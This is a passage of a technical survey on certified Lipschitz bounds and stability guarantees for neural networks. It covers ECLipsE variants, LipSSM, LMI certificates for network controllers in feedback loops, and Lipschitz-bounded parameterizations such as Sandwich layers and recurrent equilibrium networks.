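ECLipsE-Fast uses one of many possible formulas for $T_k$. Syed and Hu point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the recursion can continue with any diagonal $T_k$ for which $T_k^{-1} - \tfrac12\Gamma_k$ has only positive eigenvalues. Their simplest alternative multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast choice by a number $c$ between 0 and 2. In the ramp example, the bound becomes $\sqrt{2/c}$, which approaches the exact value of 1 as $c$ approaches 2.

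Their other formulas give each neuron its own multiplier. One sets it to $c$ divided by the sum of absolute values in that neuron's row of $\Gamma_k$, and a variant rescales the rows first. Another, called ECLipsE-Shift, treats the diagonal of $\Gamma_k$ exactly and uses a norm only for the rest. No formula is best for every network, so Syed and Hu suggest computing them all for several values of $c$ and keeping the smallest bound, which is safe because each result is a valid certificate.

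On MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, ECLipsE-Shift gave the lowest bounds, 3 to 8% below those of ECLipsE-Fast. Setting $c = 1.3$ also improved the simplest formula on these networks, but it worsened the bounds on deep random networks, where the row-sum formula did best. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, row sums lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. They also took less time than ECLipsE-Fast because they replace a norm calculation in every layer with addition.

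Syed and Hu compared their formulas only with ECLipsE-Fast, but they generated their random networks with Xu and Sivaranjani's code. The ECLipsE-Fast bounds in the two papers match to the printed digits at all five depths tested, so the networks are almost certainly the same. For the network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the norm product is 95.3. ECLipsE, which solves small SDPs, reaches 57.7 in 189 seconds, whereas ECLipsE-Fast takes 0.19 seconds. The row-sum formula thus closes about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE with almost no computation.

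### LipSSM: depth and time in one certificate

In all these methods, the layers only stand in for time steps. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, stack layers that really do have a memory. Each layer reads a whole sequence and produces another:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad y_t = \sigma(Cx_t + Du_t) .$$

The sequence $y$ is the input of the next layer. The simplest certificate would bound the gain of each layer and multiply the bounds, with the same waste as the norm product. LipSSM instead passes a matrix $Q_k$ from layer to layer, in the role of $X_k$, and requires for layer $k$ that

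$$\Delta x_{t+1}^\top P_k\,\Delta x_{t+1} - \Delta x_t^\top P_k\,\Delta x_t \;\le\; \Delta u_t^\top Q_{k-1}\,\Delta u_t - \Delta y_t^\top Q_k\,\Delta y_t .$$

Adding the constraint on the activation functions gives one LMI per layer. The matrix $P_k$ is constant over time, as in a certificate for a recurrent network, and $Q_k$ changes with depth, as in one for a feedforward network. Summing over time removes the stored quantities, and chaining the results over the layers leaves only the first and last $Q$. With $Q_0 = \gamma^2I$ and $Q_L = I$ for $L$ layers, the stack has incremental gain at most $\gamma$ for sequences of any length.

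Two memoryless layers show why the matrix matters. Suppose a ReLU layer multiplies its first channel by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has gain 10, so multiplying the gains gives 100, but the two layers together have gain 1. Choosing $Q_1 = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 100)$ proves the exact gain of 1 because it gives less weight to changes in the first channel and more to changes in the second.

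The theorem assumes that every layer starts with state zero. As with a single recurrent network, different starting states only add a term to the bound, here $\Delta x_0^\top P_k\,\Delta x_0$ for each layer.

Yoshino and colleagues choose the weights so that the LMI holds automatically. Measured in the distances that $P_k$, $Q_{k-1}$ and $Q_k$ define, the LMI says that a rescaled version $M$ of the block matrix with rows $(A, B)$ and $(C, D)$ has norm at most 1. They generate $M$ by the formula

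$$M = (I + K + Y)^{-1}(I - K - Y),$$

where $K$ is any matrix with $K^\top = -K$ and $Y$ is any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. The norm of $M$ then never exceeds 1, and undoing the rescaling gives $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$.

To check the guarantee, Yoshino and colleagues fixed the bound at 1 and searched for the most sensitive network and input. With one to eight layers, every search ended at a sensitivity between 0.996 and 1.000. They conclude that the bound is tight. Because the search could change the weights as well as the input, it shows only that some networks in the class reach the bound, and a given trained network may be well below it.

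Their second experiment includes networks trained to imitate the system $x_t = \alpha x_{t-1} + u_t$ with output $\tanh(x_t)$, which has a gain of $1/(1-\alpha)$ on long sequences. All models had a prescribed bound of 10. At $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9, the trained LipSSM networks had measured gains of 1.1, 1.9 and 6.0, so the certified bound was far from tight in the first two cases.

LipSSM's normalised squared error was at most 0.0031, while the best error of LipKernel, a convolutional design with the same type of guarantee, ranged from 0.13 to 0.43. LipSSM took about ten times as long to train and to run. Yoshino and colleagues present the design as a way to model longer memory, but memory cannot explain the whole difference in error. At $\alpha = 0.1$, everything older than three steps contributes only about a millionth of the variance of $x_t$, so even LipKernel's shortest filter, which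 spans three steps, covers nearly all of it. The model with that filter still had an error of 0.27, and the one with the longest filter, 11 steps, did worse than the one with 7. The convolutional models' errors are more likely to come from how the models were built or trained than from the length of their filters.

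## A feedforward network inside a feedback loop

A feedforward network often works as a controller, which reads the state of a machine and returns a command. Control engineers call the machine the plant. In the simplest case it is linear:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad u_t = f(x_t).$$

The network $f$ has no memory, but the plant has a state that each command changes and that the network reads at the next step. The plant and the network together therefore form a recurrent network, and an error in one sensor reading can affect every later command.

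A Lipschitz bound on $f$ is not enough to determine whether such a loop is reliable. With the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t$, the controller $f(x) = 0$ has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, 0, but the state grows by 10% per step. The controllers $-0.5x$ and $0.5x$ both have constant 0.5, but the state shrinks by 40% per step with the first and grows by 60% with the second.

Korda proved that global stability is undecidable even for linear plants with ReLU controllers, so any practical test will fail to confirm some stable loops. The tests below differ in how much information about the network they keep.

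### The small-gain test

Consider the plant $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + f(x_t)$, where $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. The gap between two trajectories satisfies

$$|\Delta x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|\Delta x_t| + L\,|\Delta x_t| = (0.5 + L)\,|\Delta x_t| ,$$

so the loop is contracting whenever $L < 0.5$. This is a case of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability if the gains around a loop multiply to less than 1. Here the plant has gain $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, and the condition is $2L < 1$. A constant of 0.5 is already too large in general, because $f(x) = 0.5x$ leaves every state where it is.

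The controller $f(x) = -0.9x$ fails this test, with a gain product of 1.8, even though the resulting loop, $x_{t+1} = -0.4x_t$, shrinks the state by 60% per step. It fails because the test uses only the controller's Lipschitz constant, which ignores sign. The constant is also 0.9 for $f(x) = +0.9x$, which makes the state grow by 40% per step.

A slope constraint from −0.9 to 0 keeps the sign. It covers $-0.9x$ and also nonlinear controllers such as $-0.9\tanh(x)$. If $\Delta w$ is the change in the controller's output, the constraint is $-\Delta w(\Delta w + 0.9\Delta x) \ge 0$. With multiplier 10/9, the S-procedure gives

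$$(0.5\Delta x + \Delta w)^2 - 0.25\,\Delta x^2 - \tfrac{10}{9}\,\Delta w(\Delta w + 0.9\Delta x) = -\tfrac19\,\Delta w^2 \le 0 ,$$

so the gap at least halves at every step.

Alternatively, one can move a linear part of the controller into the plant before applying the small-gain test. If $f(x) = -0.45x + r(x)$, the remainder $r$ has slopes between −0.45 and 0.45, and the new plant is $0.05x$. The contraction rate is $0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5$, as before. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, use this step for unstable plants. The plain small-gain test can never succeed for an unstable plant, because a controller that always outputs zero satisfies every Lipschitz bound and leaves the plant unstable.

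### Bounding the state directly

The main method of Wang, Weng and Daniel uses a static verifier to bound the network's commands for all measurements in a box, and it needs no Lipschitz constant. If those commands, together with the allowed disturbances, cannot push the measurements out of the box, measurements that start in the box stay there. For example, in the loop $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.9\tanh(x_t)$, if $|x_t| \le 1.8$, then $|x_{t+1}| \le 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$, so the state stays between −1.8 and 1.8. But zero is an unstable resting state of this loop, and states near it move away to about ±1.68. The method therefore proves boundedness but not stability.

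They tested it on a three-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer that balances a pole on a cart. An adversary may falsify the reading of the pole's angle at every step. With the pole allowed to deviate by 0.7 degrees, the method certified reading errors of about 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times the 0.014 degrees certified by the small-gain test. The small-gain figure is, if anything, too high, because they estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only underestimate it.

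The same experiment shows how disturbances build up in a loop. Random reading errors of up to 0.07 degrees never moved the pole by more than about 0.07 degrees in a million steps, but a sequence of errors within the same limit, designed to excite the loop's resonance, moved it by 0.44 degrees.

### A certified region of attraction

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combine the plant and every activation function in one LMI, which keeps the signs of all the weights. They aim to prove that a resting state is stable and to certify part of its region of attraction, also called its basin of attraction.

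They measure all quantities from their resting values and use a sector constraint for each neuron,

$$(w_i - \alpha_i v_i)(\beta_i v_i - w_i) \ge 0 ,$$

which places the graph of the activation function between two lines through the resting point, with slopes $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. For tanh with resting value 0, the limits 0 and 1 hold everywhere. If the plant is unstable and the network has to stabilise it, they are useless, because they allow every neuron to stay at its resting value and the controller to do nothing. On the interval from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, the lower limit rises to $\tanh(\delta)/\delta$.

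One neuron shows what this gains. Let

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - \tanh(x_t) .$$

With the local limits, the next state is between 0.2 and $1.2 - \tanh(\delta)/\delta$ times the current state, so the state shrinks as long as $\tanh(\delta)/\delta$ exceeds 0.2. This holds for every $\delta$ up to almost exactly 5. The certificate covers the whole region of attraction, because states beyond that point never return to zero.

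A contraction proof covers a much smaller range of states because it needs the slope of tanh itself to stay above 0.2, which holds only for states up to 1.44 in magnitude. Two nearby trajectories that start around 2 both end at zero, but the distance between them grows by about 13% in the first step.

For a network with several layers, the user first limits the inputs of the first-layer neurons to within $\delta$ of their resting values. Interval arithmetic carries these limits through the later layers and gives $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ for every neuron. The solver then looks for a matrix $P$ and multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

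$$|Ax + Bu|_P^2 - |x|_P^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - \alpha_i v_i)(\beta_i v_i - w_i) < 0$$

for all $x$ and $w$ that are not both zero. Since $u$ and $v$ are linear in $x$ and $w$, this is an LMI. A second condition, for each first-layer neuron $i$, is

$$\begin{bmatrix} \delta^2 & W_i \\ W_i^\top & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

where $W_i$ is that neuron's row of weights and $\succeq 0$ means that no eigenvalue is negative. As in the regional certificates for recurrent networks, it keeps the ellipsoid $|x|_P^2 \le 1$ inside the region where the sector limits are valid, so every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it and converges.

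A larger $\delta$ leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sector limits, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the largest region.

Both of their examples use controllers with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The first balances an upright pendulum with limited torque. The pendulum is nonlinear, but for angles $\theta$ up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), the difference $\theta - \sin\theta$ stays between 0 and $0.087\,\theta$. They treat this difference as another sector-bounded function, and the solver finds an ellipsoid within that range of angles.

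The second controller keeps a car in its lane at 28 m/s. The car model has four states, a limited steering angle and an unknown error in the steering actuator with a gain of up to 0.1. Adding off-by-one constraints raised the largest workable $\delta$ from 0.67 to 1.4. At $\delta = 0.6$, they raised the determinant of $P^{-1}$ from $3.2\times10^5$ to $1.1\times10^6$. The paper says this determinant is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, but the volume is proportional to its square root, so the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.4. The constraints add one state per neuron to the LMI, 64 in all. They are valid here because the proof concerns a single trajectory.

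Newer work changes the shape of the region or the class of plants. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) replaces the quadratic function with a trained function $V$ that decreases throughout a checked region. In discrete time a state can jump out of that region in one step, so the certificate uses the smallest value of $V$ among the points outside where the state could land. A trajectory that starts in the region with $V$ below that value can never reach those points. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) treats positive systems, whose states never become negative. It relies on a local version of Aizerman's conjecture, under which checking linear controllers at the sector limits is enough.

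### Fast Lipschitz methods inside the loop

An LMI that includes every neuron grows with the depth of the network, as LipSDP does. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues found a way to use the faster Lipschitz methods without discarding the sign. The plant interacts with the network only through the network's input $\xi$ and output $w$, so a proof about the loop needs only an inequality between these two:

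$$\Delta\xi^\top Y_1\Delta\xi + 2\,\Delta\xi^\top Y_3\Delta w + \Delta w^\top Y_2\Delta w \le 0 .$$

The small-gain test corresponds to $Y_1 = -L^2I$, $Y_2 = I$ and $Y_3 = 0$. The matrix $Y_3$ encodes direction. In the scalar example, $Y_1 = 0$, $Y_2 = 1$ and $Y_3 = 0.45$ constrain the slope to between −0.9 and 0.

The algorithm alternates between the network and the plant. A fast method such as ECLipsE first supplies multipliers for all layers except the last. Solving an LMI then gives $Y_2$, $Y_3$ and the plant's storage function, and another step improves $Y_1$ for the next round. The size of these LMIs depends on the plant and the last two layers. For 100 layers of 50 neurons, the largest has little more than 100 rows, whereas the full LMI has more than 5,000.

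The table gives bounds on the incremental gain from a disturbance to the output, for a plant with five states and an uncertain component. All networks have 50 neurons per layer, and the computations ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. "Row sums" refers to the row-sum formula from the previous section.

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LMI | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
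| Alternating, EP-LipSDP | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
| Alternating, ECLipsE | 8.25 | 7.90 | 8.18 | over 1 hour |
| Alternating, row sums | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| Small gain, row sums | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

With EP-LipSDP, the alternating method's results are 1 to 2% worse than the full LMI's at 20 and 60 layers, while the small-gain test's are 20 to 27% worse. Wang and colleagues report that the alternating method takes about as long as the small-gain test. Their timings cover a single check at a fixed gain, but finding the smallest provable gain takes many checks.

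They also certified a controller for spacecraft docking, in which a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller. With thrust errors of up to 5%, the full LMI bounds the gain by 1.15. The alternating method gives a bound of 1.23, which is 7% higher, and the small-gain test gives 1.79, which is 56% higher than the full LMI's bound.

These loops are all stable without the network, which makes them easier to certify than the upright pendulum. In the five-state example, the gain could still be about 6.8 if the network's output were constant, so the network accounts for little of the certified 7.7. The method cannot certify a network that has to stabilise an unstable plant on its own, because it uses the global slope limits 0 and 1. It would need local limits or a linear controller alongside the network.

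An uncertain component that varies over time can keep the trajectories of a certified loop from settling at a constant value. Wang and colleagues give an example that becomes $x_{t+1} = (0.5+\beta_t)x_t + 1$ when the offset is 1, where $\beta_t$ alternates between 0.1 and 0.2. All trajectories merge, but they end up alternating between 2.76 and 2.93.

### When the controller has its own memory

A controller needs memory if its sensors do not measure the whole state. Suppose a cart moves according to

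$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t ,$$

and the controller sees only the position $p_t$. No command of the form $u_t = -k\,p_t$ can bring the cart to rest at zero. The controller $u_t = -0.1p_t - 0.4(p_t - p_{t-1})$ can, because the previous position lets it estimate the velocity.

The proof now has to cover the plant's state and the controller's state together. A stability proof for the controller alone is not enough. Take

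$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + c\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_{t+1} = 0.5\xi_t + x_t ,$$

where $\xi$ is the controller's state. Each part is contracting on its own. With $c = 0.5$ the loop is unstable, and with $c = -0.5$ it is stable. The small-gain test, with the controller's incremental gain in place of a Lipschitz constant, gives a product of 2 in both cases.

In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) therefore stack the plant and controller states into one vector and use a single matrix $P$ for the combined state. For a fixed controller, the resulting condition is the ordinary stability LMI for a recurrent network. Their controller also has a direct linear path from measurement to command, so global sector limits can suffice even for an unstable plant.

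Designing the controller is harder because the condition multiplies its unknown weights by the unknown $P$. The condition can be rewritten to be linear in the weights and in $Q = P^{-1}$, except for a term $Q^{-1}$. Gu and colleagues replace this term with $2\bar P - \bar P Q\bar P$, where $\bar P$ is a previous guess at $P$. When $Q$ is a single number $q$, this is the tangent to the curve $1/q$ at $q = 1/\bar p$. The tangent lies below the curve, so any controller that satisfies the simplified condition also satisfies the original one. The simplified condition excludes some stable controllers, especially when the guess is poor.

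Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, extend this to equilibrium networks with a state. Setting the state matrices to zero gives a static equilibrium network, so one condition covers controllers with and without memory. Changing the supply rate in the dissipation inequality lets them certify stability or bound the ordinary gain from disturbances to errors. They also allow uncertainty in the plant, which they describe with IQCs.

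### Larger regions at a higher price

The LMIs replace even known functions, such as the sine in a pendulum, with sector bounds. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) use quadratic constraints only for the unknown parts of the plant and handle the rest directly with the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. They train a recurrent controller with two states and eight ReLUs, together with a storage function that is a quadratic form multiplied by a neural network's output. Gradient searches look for states and disturbances that violate the dissipation inequality, and training corrects those violations. The verifier then finds the largest level set on which the proof succeeds.

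The table gives certified areas (in radians times radians per second) for an upright pendulum, and total computing times on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card. The first pair of columns is for a gain bound of 100 under a torque disturbance. The second pair is for stability when the applied torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%.

| Certificate | Area, gain bound | Time | Area, uncertain torque | Time |
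|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| Verifier, no training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Verifier, trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Verifier, both trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. With the same controller and storage function as the LMI, it certifies an area 51 times as large in the first case, and training raises the factor to 78. This comparison may understate what the LMI can do, because it kept $P$ fixed from the initial design and could only change the size of the ellipsoid. A gain bound of 100 is a weak requirement, so the guarantee that the state stays in the region is probably the more useful result.

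The verifier takes minutes, compared with two seconds for the LMI, even though the plant and controller together have only four states. Branch-and-bound has to split this joint state space, so each state a recurrent controller adds makes verification harder.

Because the controller has memory, the certified region contains pairs of plant and controller states. The areas include every plant state that is in the region when paired with at least one controller state. If the controller always starts at zero, the guarantee covers only the plant states that are in the region when paired with a zero controller state, and their area may be smaller.

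## Networks trained with the guarantee built in

Most of the methods described so far compute the best provable bound for a network that has already been trained. If that bound is 200, as for one of the MNIST classifiers above, the certified radius is tiny, and no solver can improve the network. The alternative is to fix the bound before training and search only among networks that satisfy it. The certificate is available from the start, but the weights must keep satisfying its matrix inequality through thousands of updates.

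### Weights and multipliers at the same time

For one hidden layer, the LipSDP condition can be written as

$$\begin{bmatrix} \gamma I & -W^{0\top}\Lambda & 0 \\ -\Lambda W^0 & 2\Lambda & -W^{1\top} \\ 0 & -W^1 & \gamma I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the Lipschitz bound and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, scaled as for equilibrium networks. After training, $W^0$ is a matrix of known numbers, so the product $\Lambda W^0$ is linear in the unknown $\Lambda$. During training both factors are unknown. The condition is then no longer an LMI, and the set of pairs that satisfy it is not convex.

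Recurrent networks have this problem even without activation functions. The linear systems $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

both reach zero in two steps. The average of the two matrices swaps the two states forever. A straight line between two stable models can therefore leave the set of stable models.

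For the feedforward network, replacing the unknown $W^0$ with $\hat W^0 = \Lambda W^0$ removes the product. The matrix above is then linear in $\gamma$, $\Lambda$, $\hat W^0$ and $W^1$, so the condition is an LMI again. Because $\Lambda$ is diagonal with positive entries, dividing each row of $\hat W^0$ by the corresponding diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ recovers $W^0$.

Training still has to enforce a convex condition at every step. Early methods projected the weights back into the allowed set or added a barrier to the loss, a term that grows without limit as the LMI comes close to failing. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that these operations become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. A direct parameterization avoids them by using a smooth formula to turn any list of free numbers into weights that satisfy the certificate,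 so ordinary gradient descent can run on the free numbers without constraints.

### The construction for stable linear systems

The system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ is stable if some $P \succ 0$ satisfies $P - A^\top PA \succ 0$. Revay and colleagues generate such matrices with an idea from large-scale semidefinite programming: a matrix of the form $X^\top X$ never has a negative eigenvalue, whatever the entries of $X$. For $n$ states, choose any $2n \times 2n$ matrix $X$ and any $n \times n$ matrix $Y$. With a small constant $\epsilon > 0$, compute

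$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I = \begin{bmatrix} H_{11} & H_{21}^\top \\ H_{21} & H_{22} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E = \tfrac12\,(H_{11} + H_{22} + Y - Y^\top), \qquad A = E^{-1}H_{21} .$$

The matrix $E$ is invertible because $E + E^\top = H_{11} + H_{22}$ has only positive eigenvalues. Since $H$ does too, a Schur complement gives

$$H_{21}^\top H_{22}^{-1}H_{21} \;\prec\; H_{11} = E + E^\top - H_{22} \;\preceq\; E^\top H_{22}^{-1}E .$$

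The last step follows from expanding $(E - H_{22})^\top H_{22}^{-1}(E - H_{22}) \succeq 0$. With $P = E^\top H_{22}^{-1}E$ and $H_{21} = EA$, the chain becomes $A^\top PA \prec P$, which proves stability.

With a single state and the entries $p, q$ and $r, s$ in the two rows of $X$, the formula is

$$a = \frac{2(pq + rs)}{p^2 + q^2 + r^2 + s^2 + 2\epsilon} .$$

The numerator never exceeds $p^2 + q^2 + r^2 + s^2$ in size, so $a$ lies between −1 and 1. For example, $p = 3$, $q = 1$ and $r = s = 0$ give $a \approx 0.6$. A gradient step can change the four numbers in any way without making the system unstable.

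The formula also reaches every stable matrix. Given a stable $A$ with certificate $P$, scale $P$ up until there is room for $\epsilon I$, then choose $Y = 0$ and

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} P & A^\top P \\ PA & P \end{bmatrix} .$$

A simpler method, dividing a free matrix by its largest singular value, gives only matrices with a norm of at most 1, so it excludes both of the stable matrices above, whose norm is 2. Building $A$ from $X$ and $Y$ gives a larger set of stable matrices but is redundant, because $X$ and $Y$ together have $5n^2$ entries, while $A$ has $n^2$.

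### Sandwich layers

The simplest way to build a feedforward network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 is to give every weight matrix a norm of at most 1. Many published layers do this, for instance by making each matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths. The certificate is then the norm product. Because this product can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, the constraint rules out some functions that a network of the same size could compute with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For example, the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but the norms of its two weight matrices multiply to at least 2 however one scales the neurons. With two hidden neurons and a norm product of at most 1, a ramp can have slope at most 1/2.

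Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer puts the LipSDP multipliers into the weights instead. For an input $h$ the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h + b\big), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I ,$$

where $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries. The activation function sits between two weight matrices, which explains the name. The layer's Lipschitz bound is 1, and the proof is short. Let $s = \Psi\Delta w$ be the scaled change in the activation outputs. The diagonal quadratic constraint with multipliers $\Psi^2$ says that $\|s\|^2 \le \sqrt2\,s^\top B\Delta h$. Therefore

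$$\|\Delta h_{\text{out}}\|^2 = 2\|A^\top s\|^2 = 2\|s\|^2 - 2\|B^\top s\|^2 \le 2\sqrt2\,(B^\top s)^\top\Delta h - 2\|B^\top s\|^2 \le \|\Delta h\|^2 .$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from free matrices $X$ and $Y$ through the Cayley transform:

$$Z = X - X^\top + Y^\top Y, \qquad A^\top = (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z), \qquad B^\top = -2Y(I+Z)^{-1} .$$

For $1\times1$ matrices this is the textbook formula for points on a circle, $A = (1-y^2)/(1+y^2)$ and $B = -2y/(1+y^2)$.

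The ramp now fits with its full slope. Choose $\Psi = I$, offsets $(0,-1)$ and

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \frac12\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The layer returns $(r, -r)/\sqrt2$, where $r$ is the value of the ramp at $u$. A final weight matrix $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, whose norm is 1, turns this into $r$.

Stacked Sandwich layers are still an ordinary feedforward network. Multiplying the outgoing matrix of one layer by the incoming matrix of the next gives the usual weights,

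$$W^k = 2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1} ,$$

so neighbouring weight matrices share some of their free numbers. Wang and Manchester prove that the parameterization is complete: a network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a given bound exactly when suitable free numbers produce it.

They tested how close each design can get to its allowed bound by training it to fit a square wave. The wave jumps between 0 and 1, so a network fits it best with the steepest slope the bound allows. All networks had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. The table gives the largest ratio of output change to input change that a gradient search found, as a percentage of the bound.

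| Layer | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost orthogonal | 77.2% | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Orthogonal | 74.1% | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| SDP-based (residual) | 99.9% | 90.5% | 67.9% |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.0% |

In the Sandwich network with bound 1, the norms of the weight matrices multiply to 65.9. Using this product to certify the network would overestimate its sensitivity by a factor of about 66.

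### Residual layers and convolutions

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to a layer with a bypass:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h - 2WS^{-1}\sigma(W^\top h + b) .$$

Here $W$ is free and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with $S \succeq W^\top W$. One can take each diagonal entry of $S$ to be the sum of absolute values in the corresponding row of $W^\top W$, so the layer needs no matrix inverse beyond a division. With $\Delta v = W^\top\Delta h$, the proof is again one line:

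$$\|\Delta h_{\text{out}}\|^2 \le \|\Delta h\|^2 - 4\,\Delta w^\top S^{-1}(\Delta v - \Delta w) \le \|\Delta h\|^2 .$$

The multiplier is $S^{-1}$. For one ReLU neuron with $W = S = 1$, the layer computes $h - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = -|h|$, which has slope 1 for negative $h$ and −1 for positive $h$. Brau and colleagues cite a result that plain ReLU networks with a limited norm in every layer cannot represent the absolute value with its full slope.

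Combining the bounds for individual residual layers does not give the LipSDP bound for the whole network, because the multipliers of different layers cannot compensate for one another. Wang and Manchester also found weights that no rescaled SDP-based layer produces, even though the weights satisfy the underlying matrix inequality for a bound slightly above 1.

The two designs did about equally well in the 2023 image tests. The certified columns below give the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under any change of the stated Euclidean length. For example, changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels is a change of length 0.14.

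| Data and network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SDP-based, small | 41 million | 44.9% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SDP-based, extra large | 236 million | 46.5% | 36.5% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Sandwich | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SDP-based, small | 167 million | 26.6% | 19.5% | 10.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SDP-based, extra large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.0% | 12.3% |
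| Tiny ImageNet, Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 13.4% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the Sandwich network outperformed a network 28 times its size. In a separate CIFAR-100 test of accuracy under attack, a Sandwich network with 12 million parameters took 23 seconds per pass through the training data, while an SDP-based network with 118 million took 121 seconds. Orthogonal layers in the same architecture as the Sandwich network took 22 seconds, so the multipliers add almost no training time.

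These scores are now three years old. Brau and colleagues list newer designs, including LipNeXt (2026), which scales to billions of parameters. Its optimiser keeps the weights orthogonal by moving them along the curved set of orthogonal matrices, rather than using a parameterization formula.

Sandwich layers are hard to build for convolutions because the Cayley transform needs a matrix inverse, and a convolution written as one matrix is far too large to invert. Wang and Manchester therefore work with the Fourier transform of the image, where the convolution splits into one small matrix per frequency. For a 32 × 32 image and 64 output channels, each training step requires inverting 544 complex 64 × 64 matrices. The inverses can be stored after training, but the layer still has to transform its input into frequencies and back every time it runs.

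*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) parameterizes the small convolution kernel directly, so that each layer satisfies a layer-wise LMI derived by treating the convolution as a dynamical system running along the rows and columns of the image. After training, each layer is an ordinary convolution that needs no transforms, which matters when a moving robot has to process camera images in real time.

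### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, is a recurrent network that solves an equilibrium equation at each time step. Revay and colleagues add constant offsets and the term $D_{11}w_t$ to the general recurrent form of the first section:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B_2u_t + B_1w_t + b_x,$$
$$w_t = \sigma(C_1x_t + D_{12}u_t + D_{11}w_t + b_v),$$
$$y_t = C_2x_t + D_{22}u_t + D_{21}w_t + b_y .$$

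With $D_{11} = 0$, the recurrent equilibrium network reduces to the robust recurrent network of 2020, which has a single hidden layer per time step. Nonzero blocks below the diagonal of $D_{11}$ give it several layers per step, and a full $D_{11}$ gives it loops. The class contains all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks.

The network is contracting if a matrix $P \succ 0$ and positive multipliers on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ satisfy

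$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top PA - P & A^\top PB_1 + C_1^\top\Lambda \\ B_1^\top PA + \Lambda C_1 & B_1^\top PB_1 + \Lambda D_{11} + D_{11}^\top\Lambda - 2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} \prec 0 .$$

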